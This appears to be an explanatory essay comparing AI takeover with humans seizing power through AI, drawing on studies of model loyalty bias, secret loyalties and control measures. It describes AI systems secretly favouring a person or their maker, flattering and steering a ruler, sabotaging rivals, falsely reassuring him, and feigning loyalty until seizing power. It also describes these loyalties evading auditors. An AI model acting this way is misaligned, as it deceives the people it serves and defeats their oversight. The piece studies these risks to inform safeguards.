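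The effect is modest. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor alone could be due to chance, though it is clearer when the auditor and board are combined. Three of the eight models showed no clear effect, and most of the eight were small or already old when the paper appeared. So the experiment shows that a job description can influence a model's advice, but not that a model would be loyal in a coup.

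Models may also protect the companies that make them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. They scored each company's bias towards itself on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that its models always defended it and condemned the others. The score was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such bias.

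OpenAI's published rules forbid its assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The bias may be an accident of training, a deliberate choice, or a goal that the models developed themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which. At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could mean the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Biases this small wouldn't be noticeable in a single conversation, but they could reach millions of users.

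A deliberate secret loyalty can be even harder to find. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour someone only under particular conditions. Auditors who could only talk to the models never got them to admit the loyalty by asking, even when they knew roughly what kind to look for. The agenda also notes that in July 2025 users found xAI's Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

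### How to prevent a coup

Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and enough independent institutions to notice when someone breaks the rules. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy their AI from several suppliers. Developers should split the work of building a model among separate teams, keep logs that even the chief executive can't alter, and let outsiders inspect the training data. They should also tell legislators from every major party what their best models can do. Kwon and colleagues add that auditors should test for loyalty to specific people, using tools that don't come from the company they are auditing.

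Dividing power among suppliers may protect less than it seems to. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares this division to the old practice of keeping rival armed forces so that no general controls them all. It works only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. An army might buy robots from three companies, but a fourth company could still disable them all if it ran the data centres for all three.

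A determined president could also repeal the rules, but several rules together would be harder to remove. Forethought expects that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. Almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if somebody else seized power. That gives them a reason to agree on safeguards now, before anyone knows who could do it.

### The two dangers side by side

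| | A hidden superintelligence | A few people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who rules | One AI, or several that act together | A leader or small group, through AI that obeys them |
| What the ruler wants | Whatever its training gave it, which could be kind or very strange | Familiar things, such as wealth, status, revenge or a cause |
| How visible the rule is | Hidden, or known but hardly felt | Usually open after a coup, but hidden if the group works through existing institutions |
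| Whether it needs the people | Only until machines can do the work | A few accomplices at first, and later nobody |
| How it handles succession | It copies its goals to its successors | The leader must stop ageing, choose an heir or leave an AI in charge |
| What could end it | A stronger AI, a change in its goals, or its own choice to step down | Death, quarrels within the group, foreign rivals, or AI that disobeys |
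| Which remedies work | Alignment, tests for hidden goals, and the ability to live without AI | AI that refuses illegal orders, several suppliers, shared access, and tests for secret loyalties |

Rulers have always needed armies to hold power and feared that those armies would replace them. AI would make the state stronger and end the ruler's dependence on his generals, though *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that he would then depend on the AI and whoever supplies it. A superintelligence that ruled for itself would not depend on generals or on a separate AI and its supplier.

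Whether the ruler was a superintelligence or a few people using AI, everyone else would lose the power to resist by striking or revolting. Hadshar argues that once machines did the work and the fighting, a government could cancel an election with few consequences for itself, even if people were upset.

A human ruler's wishes are easier to guess than a superintelligence's, but that is only partly reassuring. The Khmer Rouge had recognisably human motives, and they murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. However, dictators often torture and censor because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours suggests that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to do either, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

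A secret loyalty should be easier to find than a goal the AI developed by itself, because the loyalty has to benefit a particular person or group. Auditors could list the executives, officials and governments in a position to plant one. They could then give a model pairs of matched questions, one where its advice would help a suspect and one where it would help a stranger. There is no such list of the goals an AI might develop by itself.

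Rule by a few people through AI could become rule by the AI itself when power has to pass to a successor. Suppose a dictator rules for 40 years through an obedient AI, trusts none of his children, and tells the AI to carry on his work after he dies. The AI must then decide what he would have thought about questions he never considered. Within a century it would be deciding most large questions by its own judgement, and lock-in could follow without any AI having seized power. If ministers kept announcing decisions in the name of his party, the public might not notice when human rule ended.

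### Who is using whom?

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a 2025 fictional scenario by Alex Kastner about an AI that secretly serves one man. The chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request. He gets a few compliant employees to give him extra permissions on the pretext of hunting for spies, and the model then makes its successors secretly loyal to him. The government soon sets up a committee to oversee the company, but too late to prevent this, and the new AI talks ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves.

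After that, the AI gives everyone good advice but the chief executive better advice. It promotes flattering stories about him on social media and occasionally sabotages his rivals. He could stage a coup but sees no need, since presidents already do what he wants. Kastner says an earlier version included a military coup, which he replaced with gradual persuasion.

A critic of Kastner's scenario doubted that a slight bias in an AI's advice could raise the odds of such an outcome more than tenfold. If the odds were otherwise 1 in 10,000, a tenfold increase would bring them to only 1 in 1,000. The critic found the story more plausible after learning that its AI was meant to be vastly better at politics than any human, but maintained the objection for weaker systems. Experiments with today's chatbots support that narrower objection, because secret persuasion had only small effects in them.

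Kastner points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is exploiting him and will later turn on him. The chief executive can't tell which he has either, since his plot depends on nobody being able to reliably inspect an AI's goals.

In principle, the test for control can tell the two cases apart. If the chief executive stopped wanting to settle Mars, a loyal AI would change course, while one that was using him would change his mind back, perhaps by showing him a worrying report about asteroids. He could test this by pretending to have changed his mind, but the AI might realise he was pretending, or might care only about questions he never thought to test.

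The reverse case is a leader who believes he is in charge but is really following his AI adviser. An absolute ruler would be especially easy to steer. In a democracy, an AI with its own aims would have to influence voters, judges, journalists and several parties, some of whom would be using other AIs. A dictator who had replaced his ministers and generals with one AI would have removed everyone who could contradict it. The AI would only have to persuade him, and could start by flattering him. The models that So and Imas tested already tended to favour what benefited their boss. An adviser with its own aims could similarly make its proposals attractive by including a benefit for the ruler in each one.

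A human seizure of power could be an early stage of rule by AI. Forethought warns that a coup using AI that only pretended to be loyal might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A subtle AI might never take power openly, and could instead leave the dictator in place to take the blame for anything that went wrong.

This possibility might deter some plotters. A would-be dictator has to be very confident in his AI's loyalty, since he would lose everything if he were wrong. But he would probably ask the AI how confident he should be, and a disloyal AI could falsely reassure him.

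### When one remedy undermines another

The sharpest conflict is over how many groups should build the most advanced AI. Forethought argues that a single project would make a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would know enough to find a secret loyalty in its AI, and its own auditing systems might share that loyalty. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to give others access to its best models. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, and a flaw in its systems would affect every robot they had.

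Several projects could watch one another, but they might also race. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on safety tests, which makes an AI with unintended goals more likely. A single project could go more slowly without falling behind, and it might keep dangerous models more secure.

Let h be how much having several projects lowers the chance that a few people seize power, and a how much it raises the chance that an AI does. Let w be how many times worse the AI's takeover would be. Leaving everything else aside, several projects are better if

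h > wa

For example, if having several projects cut the chance of a few people ruling through AI from 10% to 4% but raised the chance of rule by an AI from 10% to 13%, it would be the better choice unless rule by an AI was more than twice as bad. People who disagree about which ruler would be worse may therefore also disagree about how to organise the industry.

It is also uncertain whether merging American AI projects would slow the race to develop AI. Merging would end the race between those projects, but China might respond by speeding up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Hadshar and Davidson, finds the overall effect of merging "very unclear". It tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Sienicki and Sienicki think that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Much depends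 on whether people can still challenge decisions.

Forethought suggests a compromise if governments do create a single project: they should let several organisations sell access to its models, and have courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies leading the first project under temporary rules. A coalition makes it harder for one president to take over, but its members would have to agree quickly in an emergency.

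An army robot that refuses illegal orders is a good defence against a human coup. To refuse reliably, it has to judge for itself what is legal, even when a general insists that he is right. But if its judgement is bad or its goals are wrong, that independence makes it harder to correct. Forethought proposes an emergency off-switch that doesn't rely on the robot's judgement. However, whoever held the switch could also turn off robots that were refusing his illegal orders. Requiring several people to use it together would reduce that danger, but might delay them when the robots had gone wrong.

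Sharing powerful models is also risky because terrorists could misuse them. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to selected partners such as Apple and JP Morgan Chase so they could fix their systems before others had similar tools. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide whose systems deserved protection first. Government oversight would take that decision away from companies, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make it easier for officials to seize power.

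Some measures help against both dangers. Audits can reveal a hidden goal, whether the AI developed it on its own or its maker planted it. Strong security makes it harder for a chief executive or an AI to tamper with the next model.

### Which would be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough note, Davidson argues that a human ruler might be worse than an AI. Most people might assume the opposite, since even a selfish person usually cares about friendship, games and love. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, while developers try to reward AIs only for behaving well and can watch them far more closely than anyone watches a child. People who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and humans are capable of sadism and revenge, which an AI probably wouldn't share. He also expects a superintelligence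 to make fewer disastrous mistakes.

The relevant comparison is between the humans and the AIs that would actually seize power. Suppose we score how good their values are, with the average human at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs might average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what they will value. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, those humans would average about −2.4 and those AIs about −3.6. On these invented numbers, an AI takeover would be worse than a human one, even though AIs have better values on average.

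Davidson doubts that values work like a single score, because whether someone seizes power depends largely on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on how good their long-term aims are. An AI could have learned kindness but not restraint, much like the well-meaning hidden ruler. This possibility makes an AI takeover look less bad than the calculation implies.

Davidson also gives reasons why AI rule might be worse. Future AIs may spend most of their training on automated tasks such as writing software, which reward productivity more than kindness. An AI trained this way might fill the future with efficient projects of no value to anyone. A human dictator, once secure, might become more generous because he no longer had to fight for power. Davidson still leans towards thinking that human rule would be worse. A commenter on his essay recalled that several people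 had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average than AI takeover.

People also disagree widely about which danger is likelier. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. For someone who gives AI takeover a 30% chance, that is between 1.4% and 14% overall. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem and extreme power concentration among the next most pressing. It also says power might stay widely spread if AI doesn't become capable enough to concentrate it, if no developer gains a lasting lead, or if existing institutions adapt in time. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, gradual disempowerment could still produce what the computer scientist David Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours as a future no one wants.

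Progress on alignment would shift the balance of risk from AI taking power towards a few people using AI to take it. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence has a 50% chance of taking power, and that a few people have a 10% chance of doing so using an aligned one. If alignment is as likely to succeed as to fail, the overall chances are 25% for the AI and 5% for the people. If better research raises the chance of successful alignment to 90%, they become 5% and 9%. The total danger falls by more than half, but most of what remains comes from people. This calculation treats the two risks as separate, but a dictator whose AI was quietly steering him would be an example of both.
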